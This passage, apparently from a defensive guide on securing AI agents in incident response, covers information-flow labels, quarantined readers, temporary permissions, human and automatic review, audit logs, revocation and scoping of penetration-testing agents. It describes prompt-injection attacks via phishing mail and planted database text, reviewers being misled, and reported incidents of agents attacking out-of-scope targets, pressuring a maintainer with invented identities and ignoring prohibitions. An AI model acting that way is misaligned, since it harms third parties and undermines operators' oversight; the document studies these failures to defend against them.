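| An intelligence report on the attacker | Secret | Secret | Secret system only |
| Another fault report | Unclassified | Secret | Secret system only |

The last row matters because a language model mixes everything it has read. Software can't reliably tell which document each sentence of the output came from, so it treats all of the output as Secret. Under a second rule, the agent may not fetch the intelligence report for Ana if she has only Confidential clearance. *Parallax* (2026) sums up the two rules in the traditional phrase "no read up, no write down".

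Secrecy labels would not have saved the colleague's laptop, because isolating it discloses no document. That takes a second label for trust, which marks text as untrusted if an outsider could have written it. The combined label of several items is untrusted if any one of them is:

(Secret, trusted) + (Confidential, untrusted) = (Secret, untrusted)

A policy can then use both parts of the label:

```
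ALLOW isolate_device IF
    session.trust = trusted
    AND device_id.trust = trusted

ALLOW send_message IF
    every recipient may read the message
```

Once the phishing email enters the session, the agent may still write to the case file but can no longer isolate anything. The earlier rule, which blocked isolation after the agent had read reported mail, was a special case of this restriction. A trust label covers attackers' text from any source, including a log field that nobody thought to write a rule for.

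### CaMeL and FIDES

Two systems from 2025 apply these labels to agents. Both build on a pattern that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. A planning model can call tools, while a separate quarantined model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text so that the planning model doesn't see it.

In CaMeL, the planning model turns the user's request into a short program before the agent reads anything. Untrusted data can affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a new one (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*). CaMeL also tracks where each value came from and who may receive it, and checks both at every tool call.

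FIDES, from Microsoft, lets the agent plan as it goes. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) describes how it replaces untrusted text with a variable, a named placeholder such as `#email_1`. The planning model can pass the variable to a tool without seeing its contents. It can also query the quarantined model about the contents, or open the variable, in which case it carries an untrusted label for the rest of the session.

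On AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against an unprotected GPT-4o agent and none against FIDES. With the policy checks in FIDES turned off, 21 attacks succeeded, so the protection depends on the checks as well as the variables. The percentages below are the shares of tasks completed when no attack was under way.

| Setting | Unprotected | Labels and checks only | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
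| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Workplace chat | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding text in variables recovered part of the loss in three settings but made results on the travel tasks worse, mainly because GPT-4o was bad at using variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Better models should reduce the loss, but they can't remove it when a task requires the agent to follow instructions in an untrusted file.

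FIDES also does not stop outsiders from inferring information from the agent's choice of actions. For example, an intruder whose connection to LT-2231 suddenly drops can guess that the security team has noticed.

CaMeL's protection can fail when agents hand work to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL. One agent read a database that contained a planted instruction, and the orchestrator put the resulting summary into its request to a third agent. That agent treated the whole request as trusted and emailed private data to an outsider.

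Their repair sends trusted instructions and untrusted data through separate channels, so the receiving agent's planning model sees only the instructions. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with the repair. The drop from 0.2% to zero understates the gain, because the attack they designed for this gap worked against ordinary CaMeL.

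SPA extends labels to memory. Its planning model sees only a description of each saved item, and the contents keep their original label when a later task uses them. The attack success rate fell to zero on AgentDojo and to 0.2% on a version with several requests in a row. However, the agent also completed far fewer tasks. On AgentDojo its completion rate was 29.0%, compared with 53.0% without SPA, and on the multi-request version it was 35.3%, compared with 62.5%.

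In *The Devil is in the Context*, CaMeL let through 2.5% of the new attacks and completed 27.5% of tasks, while a filter called PromptArmor let through 7.5% and completed 90%. A team might reasonably choose the filter for sorting a large queue of reports, but it is a poor basis for letting an agent disconnect laptops. Ma and colleagues' results suggest that the share of attacks a filter lets through can rise once attackers adapt to it.

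### When nearly everything is untrusted

One objection to strict labels is that they would soon leave a security agent unable to act. Once the agent opens a phishing email, its session becomes untrusted and it can't contain the attack it has just found. Girrens and Wang found this problem even in office tasks, where most of SPA's losses came from plans that used outside information in an action, as the user wanted. In incident response, nearly every action depends on evidence the attacker has touched.

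*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under its rules, once a session's label blocks a call, further reading cannot unblock it. The call can proceed only if someone or something makes an exception. This exception is called declassification when it releases secret information and endorsement when it accepts untrusted information. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends limiting each exception to a defined purpose.

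Rearranging the agents only slightly limits the spread of strict labels. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated this spread between agents without using a language model. Labels spread further when messages passed through a central orchestrator than when agents communicated directly. Using more agents, or giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them, slowed the spread, but more agents also meant more connections to monitor. Even the ideal layout did not stop the spread.

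A team can let an agent read more data safely by labelling individual fields instead of whole records. In a sign-in log, the company's own system writes the time, the account and whether the password was correct, while the visitor's software supplies the browser name. The agent can read the first three fields and remain trusted. But the label only shows who wrote the field, so a sign-in that an attacker staged with a stolen password would still count as trusted.

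**Quarantined readers** handle untrusted text. In APPA, the agent starts a temporary copy of itself to read the email. The copy's session becomes untrusted, while the main session keeps its label and receives only a short answer in an approved format. APPA completed 64.2–91% of tasks, with no successful attacks in 1,320 protected runs. Those figures apply to the policies Kravchenko and colleagues tested, and a company would have to write its own policies. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets the reader keep some tools but restricts them once it has read untrusted text. For example, a reader could look up a web address before opening the email that contains it.

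**Fixed output formats** limit what the reader can pass on. A choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits of information, so a yes-or-no answer carries one bit, too little to hold an instruction. FIDES can record the format as part of the label, and a policy may then accept a yes-or-no answer where it would reject free text. With a quarantined reader, the phishing case could run like this:

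1. The agent reads the alert number, the recipient and the identifier LT-2231 from fields that the company's own software filled in.
2. A quarantined reader opens the email and chooses one of four answers: password theft, malware, harmless or unsure.
3. The agent receives "password theft" and checks the trusted fields of the sign-in log.
4. The agent proposes to isolate LT-2231. The policy accepts the four-way answer as a basis for isolation, and the device identifier came from the alert, so the call goes through.

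The false claim about the colleague's laptop never reaches the model that chooses the action. But the hidden text could still cause the reader model to answer "harmless", which may be all the attacker wants. In Pandey and Bhujang's test, false claims of authority fooled the model in 33% of classifications even when it could give only fixed answers. Fixed formats therefore protect containment much better than triage, and the reader model's answer alone should not close an alert.

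The list of options also has to be short. A reader allowed to name any of 512 laptops can pass on nine bits, which is enough to specify which one to target. If the reader has to choose a device at all, the agent should offer only laptops that trusted records already connect to the incident.

**Data minimisation** means giving each agent only the information its task needs. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposes a long-lived agent that holds the user's information and a temporary agent for each task. A filter between them passes on only what the task needs, and the system discards the temporary agent afterwards, along with any instruction it picked up. The phishing reader needs only one email, so it gets no access to the rest of the mailbox, the incident history or the list of staff, and an attacker who controls it has little to steal.

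A person can also make the exception. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that plans around its labels and can ask the user to endorse a whole document once instead of approving each action that follows from it. With the o4-mini model, it needed about half as many human decisions as FIDES and completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). Endorsing a document makes sense for a colleague's to-do list, but Ben should never endorse a phishing email, so he would have to approve the individual actions.

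Some investigations produce findings that don't fit into a few fixed answers. If Ben wants to know what an unfamiliar piece of malware does, he needs several paragraphs, and the agent that writes them has to read the attacker's code. That report is marked as derived from untrusted material in the case file. Ben can read it, but the agent can't use it to justify isolating a laptop unless he approves the call.

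## Temporary access, human approval, logs and revocation

Because the agent can't disable accounts, it has to wait for Ben when it finds an intruder at night. The company could add this permission to the agent's role, but the agent would have it all the time, including while it reads an attacker's email. Just-in-time elevation avoids this by giving the agent an extra permission for one case and removing it soon afterwards.

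### Temporary permissions

Microsoft recommends that an agent keep one stable identity and a minimal standing role, and that only the extra permissions be temporary. For the stolen account, this could work as follows:

1. **Baseline.** The agent has only its usual role.
2. **Request.** The agent finds a sign-in from abroad and requests permission to disable the account. The request has to name an open incident, in this case incident 52.
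3. **Decision.** Software checks that the account belongs to the incident and to an ordinary employee, then pages Ben. Ana could not approve the request, because she may not disable accounts herself.
4. **Grant.** Ben approves, and the authorisation server issues a token with narrow limits.
5. **Use.** The agent calls the directory, the system that manages the company's accounts. The directory verifies the token and carries out the call.
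6. **Return.** The grant ends on its own, and the agent is back to its baseline.

The grant could look like this:

```
agent       = triage-agent
approved_by = ben
incident    = 52
account     = U-4407
operations  = disable_account, end_sessions
max_uses    = 1 each
valid       = 03:12 to 03:22
```

Let B be the baseline permissions. At time t the agent has

P(t) = B ∪ { permissions in g : start(g) ≤ t < end(g), and g has uses left }

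where g is any grant it has received. The operator policy and the task scope still apply on top of this.

The expiry time matters most because, as Microsoft warns, temporary access without one becomes permanent in practice. Many companies don't yet use temporary access. In a survey reported by Cequence, which sells protection for AI agents, 94% of IT and security leaders were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed. But only 33% set agents up with least privilege, and the rest relied on broad standing permissions.

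A time limit alone is a crude control. Surapani and colleagues point out that a token can remain valid after the task is finished, and that a call that was proper as the first step may be improper as the fiftieth. The grant above therefore also limits the number of uses, and it should end when incident 52 is closed.

A grant can also expire too early. Suppose the directory is slow, and the ten minutes run out after the agent has blocked new sign-ins but before it has ended existing sessions. The account appears disabled, but an attacker who signed in an hour ago can still read mail. Ending sessions first wouldn't help, because if the grant expired before the agent blocked new sign-ins, the attacker could sign back in with the stolen password.

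The best fix is for the directory to offer both steps as one operation, check the grant when the operation starts, and then complete both steps. If the directory can't do this, the agent should mark the incident as partly contained and request a new grant, listing in the request what it has done and what remains. Without that list, Ben might mistake the second request for a duplicate and ignore it. The software shouldn't extend grants automatically, because an attacker who controlled the agent could then keep one open indefinitely.

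### What the approver needs to see

Ben's approval adds little if all he sees is a button marked "Allow". Surapani and colleagues recommend showing the operation, the target system, the arguments, the kinds of data involved, the sources that influenced the request and the scope. The approver should also be able to narrow or edit the request, as well as accept or refuse it. For the stolen account, Ben might see this:

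| Item | What Ben sees |
|---|---|
| Action | Disable account U-4407 and end its sessions |
| Owner | Payroll clerk with no administrator roles |
| Evidence | Sign-in from abroad at 02:58, from the company's own log |
| Untrusted material the agent has read | The phishing email |
| Effect | The clerk cannot work until Ben restores the account |
| Choices | Approve once, edit, refuse |

Software should fill in these entries from the call and company records. A summary written by the agent is weak evidence, because a model misled by a malicious email will produce a plausible explanation for the wrong action.

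Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the same problem with an automatic reviewer for its coding agent, Claude Code. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Adding those made the reviewer worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. The test used a model as the reviewer, but there is little reason to think a person woken in the middle of the night would be harder to persuade.

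The approval must also apply to one exact call. If the agent changes the account number after Ben agrees, the enforcement point should treat the call as a new request.

Some actions can be reviewed after they run. Claude Code edits files inside a project without asking its reviewer, because developers can inspect and undo the edits through version control. In security operations, an AI tool could reasonably isolate one ordinary laptop without prior approval if someone checks the record within hours and can reconnect the laptop.

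Human oversight of AI varies between organisations. ISACA (2026), a professional body for auditors and security specialists, polled more than 3,400 people about AI in their organisations. Of these, 36% said that people approve most AI actions beforehand, 26% said that people review selected actions afterwards, and 20% did not know how people oversee AI decisions.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But 62% of users had at some point turned off the prompts, either entirely or for shell commands.

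Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than Ben would. They were also reviewing code, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that its automatic reviewer beats a person. Still, the gap is too large for those reasons to fully explain, and the decline over a session is what we would expect from fatigue.

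Adding those testers to the automatic reviewer would have stopped only six more commands, for a total of 943 of 1,053, or 89.6%.

People do reject proposals that are worth their attention. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. A security team could therefore have the agent propose a containment plan, such as isolating LT-2231, disabling the account and deleting the phishing email from 14 mailboxes. Ben would review the plan once and, if he approved it, the enforcement point would allow only the calls listed in the plan.

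### Automatic review by a second model

In August, OpenAI urged Daybreak customers who use Codex to switch from full-access mode to auto-review, in which a second agent approves or refuses risky actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Codex acts freely inside a sandbox that restricts its network access and the files it can change. When it asks to do something outside the sandbox, the second agent considers what the user wanted, the company's security policy and the likely damage.

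In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three, so a person had to answer three requests instead of 720.

Both companies have published how many dangerous actions their reviewers stop:

| Reviewer | Test | Dangerous actions stopped |
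|---|---|---|
| OpenAI auto-review | Invented cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 90.3% |
| OpenAI auto-review | Invented prompt injections that run code or leak data | 99.3% |
| Anthropic auto mode | 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 83% |
| Anthropic auto mode | 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | 94.3% |
| Anthropic auto mode | Attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 93% |

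The tests differ too much to rank the two products. The 83% figure is the most relevant to a security team because it comes from real work, but it is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 70% and 91%. Only 0.4% of ordinary calls were wrongly blocked.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorise overwriting its history. Ben's request to contain "whatever is infected" could lead to the same mistake, because it seems to cover any laptop that an email describes as infected.

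Delegation makes consent even harder to judge. A sub-agent receives its instructions from the orchestrator, and these look like the user's words to a reviewer. Anthropic therefore checks each task when the orchestrator hands it over. It checks the sub-agent's actions again when the sub-agent returns its results, but this second check can only attach a warning.

According to its documentation, OpenAI designed auto-review to evaluate only requests to cross a boundary. If an administrator has already allowed the agent to reach the device management server without asking, auto-review does not check the call that isolates a laptop. Trębacz and colleagues add that testers misled the system into approving commands, and that it gives no guarantee against a model that hides its intentions.

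Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare the two products by running 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. No attacks succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with auto-review. The difference reflects the models more than their reviewers, since only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models without a reviewer. OpenAI's reviewer cut the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI has since updated auto-review, which could change its result.

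Both products give the agent a reason for each refusal so that it can look for a safer method. In *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*, Goli (2026) argues that a refusal should not quietly become an instruction to find another route. Anthropic addresses this by stopping the agent after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session and bringing in a person. If nobody is available, the program ends. For an overnight security run, it should also page Ben, or containment will stop.

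Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves. That advice is sound if such requests are rare. The automatic reviewer can screen every request and leave Ben a handful a week to decide, which he has a fair chance of reading properly.

### Emergency access

The normal rules sometimes stop the defenders, for example if an attacker disables the approval system or locks Ben out of his account. Companies usually prepare for this with a "break-glass" account, which has broad permissions and which nobody uses in ordinary work.

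Only a few named people should have access to the emergency account, and an agent should never use it. If an agent could declare an emergency, an attacker could trick it into doing so with an email. Uppala's experiment showed that false claims of authority can work. Giving an agent an emergency role through the steps above is safer because the enforcement point still checks every call.

The emergency account must work when other systems don't, so it shouldn't depend on the company's usual sign-in service. Ben could use a hardware key from a sealed envelope. Signing in should alert several people at once, including someone outside the security team, and the session should end after a fixed time. The record should include Ben's name, the incident, the reason, the start and end times, and every command. The next day, someone who did not use the account reviews the record and replaces the credentials.

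Claude Code has a smaller version of this rule. Its reviewer is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending company secrets to an outside server. A user who wants to take such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally, which makes it clear who decided.

### What the log must contain

When the payroll clerk complains the next morning about being locked out, Ana has to work out what happened. Microsoft lists the fields that make this possible, and Goli adds the policy version, the approval and the origin of the material that the agent read. A record for the disabled account might contain the following:

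| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Linking identifier | run-8841 |
| Time | 03:21:48 |
| Agent | `triage-agent` |
| User behind it | None; an alert started the run |
| Role and grant | Baseline role, grant-317 |
| Scope | Account U-4407, incident 52 |
| Call and arguments | `disable_account(account_id="U-4407")` |
| Decision | Allowed under policy version 12 |
| Approval | Ben at 03:12, with a copy of what he saw |
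| Material read | Sign-in log, phishing email |
| Result | New sign-ins blocked |

The linking identifier appears in the records of every system involved, from the orchestrator to the directory. Ana can search for run-8841 and find another record, from 17 seconds later, showing that the directory refused `end_sessions` because the grant had expired. This tells her that the attacker may still have a session open. Without the identifier, she would have to match records from several systems by their times, which is slow and unreliable when many agents run at once.

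The enforcement point and the target system should write the audit logs. Microsoft warns that logging only the model's replies is useless to investigators, because the replies don't establish which calls ran or who authorised them.

The ban on deleting logs has to cover editing them too, or the agent could still hide what it did. The team can send each record at once to storage that accepts new entries but no edits, under an administrator who doesn't run the agent. It can also chain the records together:

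hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, recordᵢ)

H is a function that turns its input into a short fingerprint. If someone alters an old record, every later fingerprint stops matching. The mismatch reveals tampering only if the company keeps a recent fingerprint somewhere the intruder can't reach. By default, Codex stores its auto-review transcripts in a folder on the user's computer, which is convenient for adjusting the policy but doesn't replace a protected copy.

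### How many companies can audit their agents

*Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes an October survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in 10 markets. The survey came from Illumio, which sells software that divides networks into isolated segments. It found that 70% of organisations let AI make decisions that had required human approval a year earlier, while 49% could fully see and audit every action an agent took. So at least 21% of organisations had handed over such decisions without being able to audit every action.

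*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 84% of respondents claimed visibility into how AI systems access data and other systems. The wording of the question mattered a great deal, because visibility is much easier to claim than a record of every action.

The 70% covers AI decisions of all kinds and includes organisations that still require approval for most of them. For security operations, 32% were comfortable letting AI run investigations without human review, and 26% were comfortable letting it grant or revoke access. Practice may be more cautious. *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), from Darktrace, another security vendor, found that 14% of security professionals let AI take some action against threats independently, while 70% required approval. The survey covered 1,540 people in late 2025, so some companies may have loosened their rules since.

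Identity surveys point to similar gaps in the records. Surapani and colleagues cite one in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More than two thirds of organizations cannot clearly distinguish AI agent from human actions* is based on 228 survey responses. Aembit, which sells access control for software, paid for that survey and helped write the questions. Nearly all of these figures come from companies that sell a remedy, so they are better evidence that the problem is common than of its exact size.

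### Revoking an agent's access

Suppose Ben discovers at 09:20 that the agent has been following instructions from an email, and he disables its account. The agent can no longer get new tokens, but it may still have one issued at 09:00 that is valid for an hour. Many systems check a token's signature and expiry time without checking with the authorisation server whether it has been cancelled, so they will accept this one until 10:00.

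Short-lived tokens reduce the delay between revoking access and the access ending, and a system can remove that delay by checking each call with the authorisation server. These checks add work for the server and make every call depend on it, so a company might use them only for containment actions and account changes. The same weakness affected the stolen employee account, where the attacker stayed inside because the account was disabled without ending its sessions.

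Sub-agents may also keep running after the orchestrator stops. Each can have its own token, and the response sub-agent in the earlier example had its own credential. Ben therefore needs to do more than disable one account:

1. He adds a rule at the enforcement point that blocks every call from the agent and from any run it started. This takes effect immediately for calls that pass through it.
2. He revokes the tokens and credentials of the agent and its sub-agents.
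3. He stops the running processes and cancels queued or scheduled actions, such as an isolation set for noon.
4. He replaces any passwords or keys that the agent could have read.
5. He uses the log to find out what the agent did and reverses what he can.

In ISACA's poll, 56% of respondents did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, and 32% thought they could do it within an hour. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey of 600 security chiefs by the vendor Trellix, in which detecting and responding to risks from AI agents took 15 hours on average.

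Stopping an agent quickly depends on noticing the problem as well as having an off switch. Goli compares two recent incidents. When an agent misbehaved during a test at the UK AI Security Institute, monitoring picked up unusual traffic and the team contained the incident within an hour. When an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on an Australian government portal on 18 June, the agency responsible did not hear of it until 10 September, 84 days later.

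Microsoft advises teams to practise disabling the agent, replacing its credentials and undoing common mistakes, just as they test other features. In a simple drill, a test agent and its sub-agents make a harmless call every few seconds. Someone shuts them down without warning the team that built them, then checks the log for the time of the last successful call. If a sub-agent is still reading alerts twenty minutes later, it is using a token the team forgot about. Running one drill during a simulated intrusion is also useful, because Ana and Ben would then have to finish the containment by hand.

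## Keeping security-testing agents to authorised targets

After the phishing case, Ben wants to know how far the attacker could have got with the stolen password. He sets up an agent to play the attacker. It starts with an ordinary employee's account and tries to reach the payroll data. It has to run commands on other machines, exploit flaws and use any passwords it finds, things a defensive agent should rarely or never do.

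Taking away a security-testing agent's attack tools would make it safe, but the test would then find very little. Access controls therefore have to limit which systems the agent attacks, when, and with whose permission. The model's own refusals offer less protection in this work, because testers often use a model that its supplier has trained to refuse less. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* argues that the more freedom a team gives such a model, the more carefully the team has to control where the model operates and what it can reach.

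### Why "penetration tester" says too little

Suppose the agent holds a role called Penetration Tester, which includes the permission `exploit_service`. The company has approved a test from Monday evening to Wednesday morning on a copy of the payroll server. The role allows every call in this table:

| Target and time | Does the role allow it? | Is it authorised? |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the payroll server, Tuesday at 20:00 | Yes | Yes |
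| The same copy, Thursday at noon | Yes | No, the test is over |
| Live payroll server, Tuesday at 20:00 | Yes | No, the company excluded it |
| Payroll vendor's support site | Yes | No, the vendor has not agreed |
| Fake sign-in page from the phishing email | Yes | No, the company does not own the server |

Ben's employer cannot authorise an attack on the last target, though it may be the most tempting, because the server belongs to someone else. Attackers often put such pages on an innocent business's hacked website. A role permits an operation on a kind of object, but permission to test comes from each system's owner and lasts only for an agreed time.

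### Turning a written scope into limits

Before a test, the testers and the owner of the systems agree on a scope of engagement. This document lists the targets, the exclusions, the dates, the permitted methods and the people to call if something breaks. A human tester reads it and fills any gaps with common sense. For an agent, the team has to turn each part into a limit that software can enforce:

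| Part of the scope | Enforced limit |
|---|---|
| Targets and exclusions | A list of permitted addresses, with everything else blocked |
| Test network only | Egress rules, which control outgoing connections |
| Accounts supplied for the test | Credentials that work only on the test systems |
| Dates and hours | Automatic expiry of the agent's access |
| When to stop | Conditions that end the run without waiting for the model |

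Ben's test could have this policy:

```
ALLOW connect IF
    agent = "pentest-agent"
    AND address IN {payroll_copy, test_directory}
    AND Monday 18:00 <= current_time < Wednesday 06:00
    AND test.status = "running"

OTHERWISE DENY

STOP test IF
    denied_connections >= 3
    OR target is failing
    OR monitoring is offline
```

The egress rules have to cover the whole test network, not just the agent's own machine. Ben wants to find out whether the agent can take over the payroll copy, and if it does, it can send traffic from there. If the copy still has the live server's connections, the agent could use them to reach the live systems.

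If the copy contains real passwords, the agent may find one that also opens the live payroll server, so Ben can replace them with invented ones before the test. When a test has to run on live systems, the agent can report any password it finds and wait for Ben to decide whether to allow its use. A firm that tests several clients should give each engagement its own agent identity and credentials, so that an agent working for one client cannot get into another's network.

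These limits can be summed up with two sets. Let A be the systems that their owners have authorised the agent to attack, and R the systems it can reach:

excess reach = R \ A

A security-testing agent can usually reach some systems it is not authorised to test, because it needs supporting services such as a place to download tools. When those systems belong to other people, only their own defences and the model's restraint protect them from the agent. The team can limit this extra access by copying approved tools to an internal server that the agent can read but not change.

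### The UK AI Security Institute incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, had agents try to break into simulated networks, known as cyber ranges, and retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* records 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of them, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet.

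| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and used several invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. It also sent messages and files to real people, and left public notes offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, though it said harm was narrowly avoided in several cases.

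None of the agents broke out of the isolated environment. AISI had given them internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to measure what the models could do. These conditions are closer to a penetration test than to ordinary chatbot use. In a penetration test, the agent also has a difficult goal, a network connection and a model with reduced safeguards.

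The agents were authorised to attack only the cyber range, but they could also reach much of the public internet. According to OpenAI (2026), the prompt named the networks they were allowed to attack and several systems that were out of scope, but gave no explicit rules for using the internet. AISI had assumed that models with alignment training would not need such rules.

The task itself added to the pressure to go out of scope. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within scope. That does not fully explain the behaviour, because agents also went out of scope when they had the instructions they needed. Still, a testing agent should have an acceptable way to fail. If it cannot reach the payroll data by the permitted routes, its instructions should tell it to report that and stop, because the result is useful to Ben.

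The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, and staff found them three days later through AISI's general security monitoring. AISI had not been monitoring the runs in real time. It paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most evaluation work around the start of October, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026). By then it had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and changed how it designs evaluations.

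### Telling the model that the target was real

Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as "personas" in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI tested whether a clearer prompt would help by replaying the incident with simulated tools. They restarted the model from just before it submitted the malicious code, with up to 16 edits to its summary of the work so far. The edits stated or implied that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the model was on the real internet.

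With about four edits, the model usually answered correctly when the researchers asked whether an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when they let it continue the task, it kept attacking in every run, even with all 16 edits. After they added a section with an instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

An outright prohibition therefore worked much better than the facts alone, and any team that uses a testing agent should include one. But the model still attacked in 12% of runs, which is far too often for a company to rely on the wording. The researchers put the prohibition in the model's summary, and it might have worked better in the operator's main instructions. Teams often check an agent before a test by asking it what it may attack. The replay suggests this check is unreliable, because Mythos 5 could answer correctly and then attack an unauthorised target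 anyway.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine runs that affected real people and organisations. Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) reports that Anthropic judged the behaviour severe, and describes serious overreach and dishonesty.

### Training a model to stay in scope

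In July, agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while pursuing an assigned task. OpenAI later tried to reduce this risk by training GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra, to keep to the targets a researcher has authorised.

*OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) describes an OpenAI test called ExploitGym Honeypot. The model works on a hard task and can also reach several services that OpenAI deliberately left weakly protected. An attack on any of them counts as a violation.

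| Model | Safety instructions | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No | 5.51% |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No | 0.07% |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Yes | 0% |

The rate improved to roughly one eightieth of its earlier level, and the model remained useful for security research. In an early campaign on Firefox, it found 81 previously unknown flaws that Mozilla, the browser's developer, rated high severity.

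Small rates add up when agents run often, however. If each run has a 0.07% chance of a violation, the chance of at least one in 1,000 runs is about 50%:

1 − (1 − 0.0007)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.50

The finding of zero violations also calls for some caution. A test with no violations in 1,000 runs would still be compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 0.3%. A honeypot tests only one temptation, an easy target next to a hard one. In a September change to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI warned that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

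Results for GPT-6 Astra, the model on which GPT-6 Cyber is based, show how much depends on the test. In OpenAI's own figures, which Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Järviniemi and colleagues found the opposite order. They put eight models through 100 simulated security challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They also examined the main reason each model gave in its written reasoning when it held back:

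| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

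GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because an attack looked too difficult, so its score is weak evidence of restraint. Opus 5.5 usually gave a better reason, but the newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect they were in an alignment test, so they might behave differently in a real engagement.

Astra's 32% is harder to interpret because, in 89% of its runs, its reasoning included statements that the tool results were fabricated, so it may have treated the outsiders as fictional. The attacks were still outside the scope it had been given. GPT-6 Cyber was not among the eight models tested, so the results don't show whether its additional training would have helped.

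Practical obstacles are becoming a less dependable way to keep agents out of unauthorised systems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, with safeguards disabled, solved the institute's hardest cyber range in every completed run, even though the range's designers had not planted a route for them to find. A team can't assume that an agent will be unable to break into a system left within its reach.

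### Enforced limits and trained restraint

An enforced limit blocks connections to unauthorised targets, whatever the model concludes about them. AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. This is the right starting point for companies too, but the limit is only as reliable as its list of authorised targets. The model's own restraint can sometimes help when the list is inadequate.

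Suppose the written scope covers "the payroll system and its supporting servers", and the agent discovers a backup server that nobody listed. An enforced list blocks the connection, and Ben has to decide whether the server is in scope. This takes time, and he may be tempted to avoid such questions by permitting a range of addresses. The list would then allow the backup server and every unrelated machine in that range.

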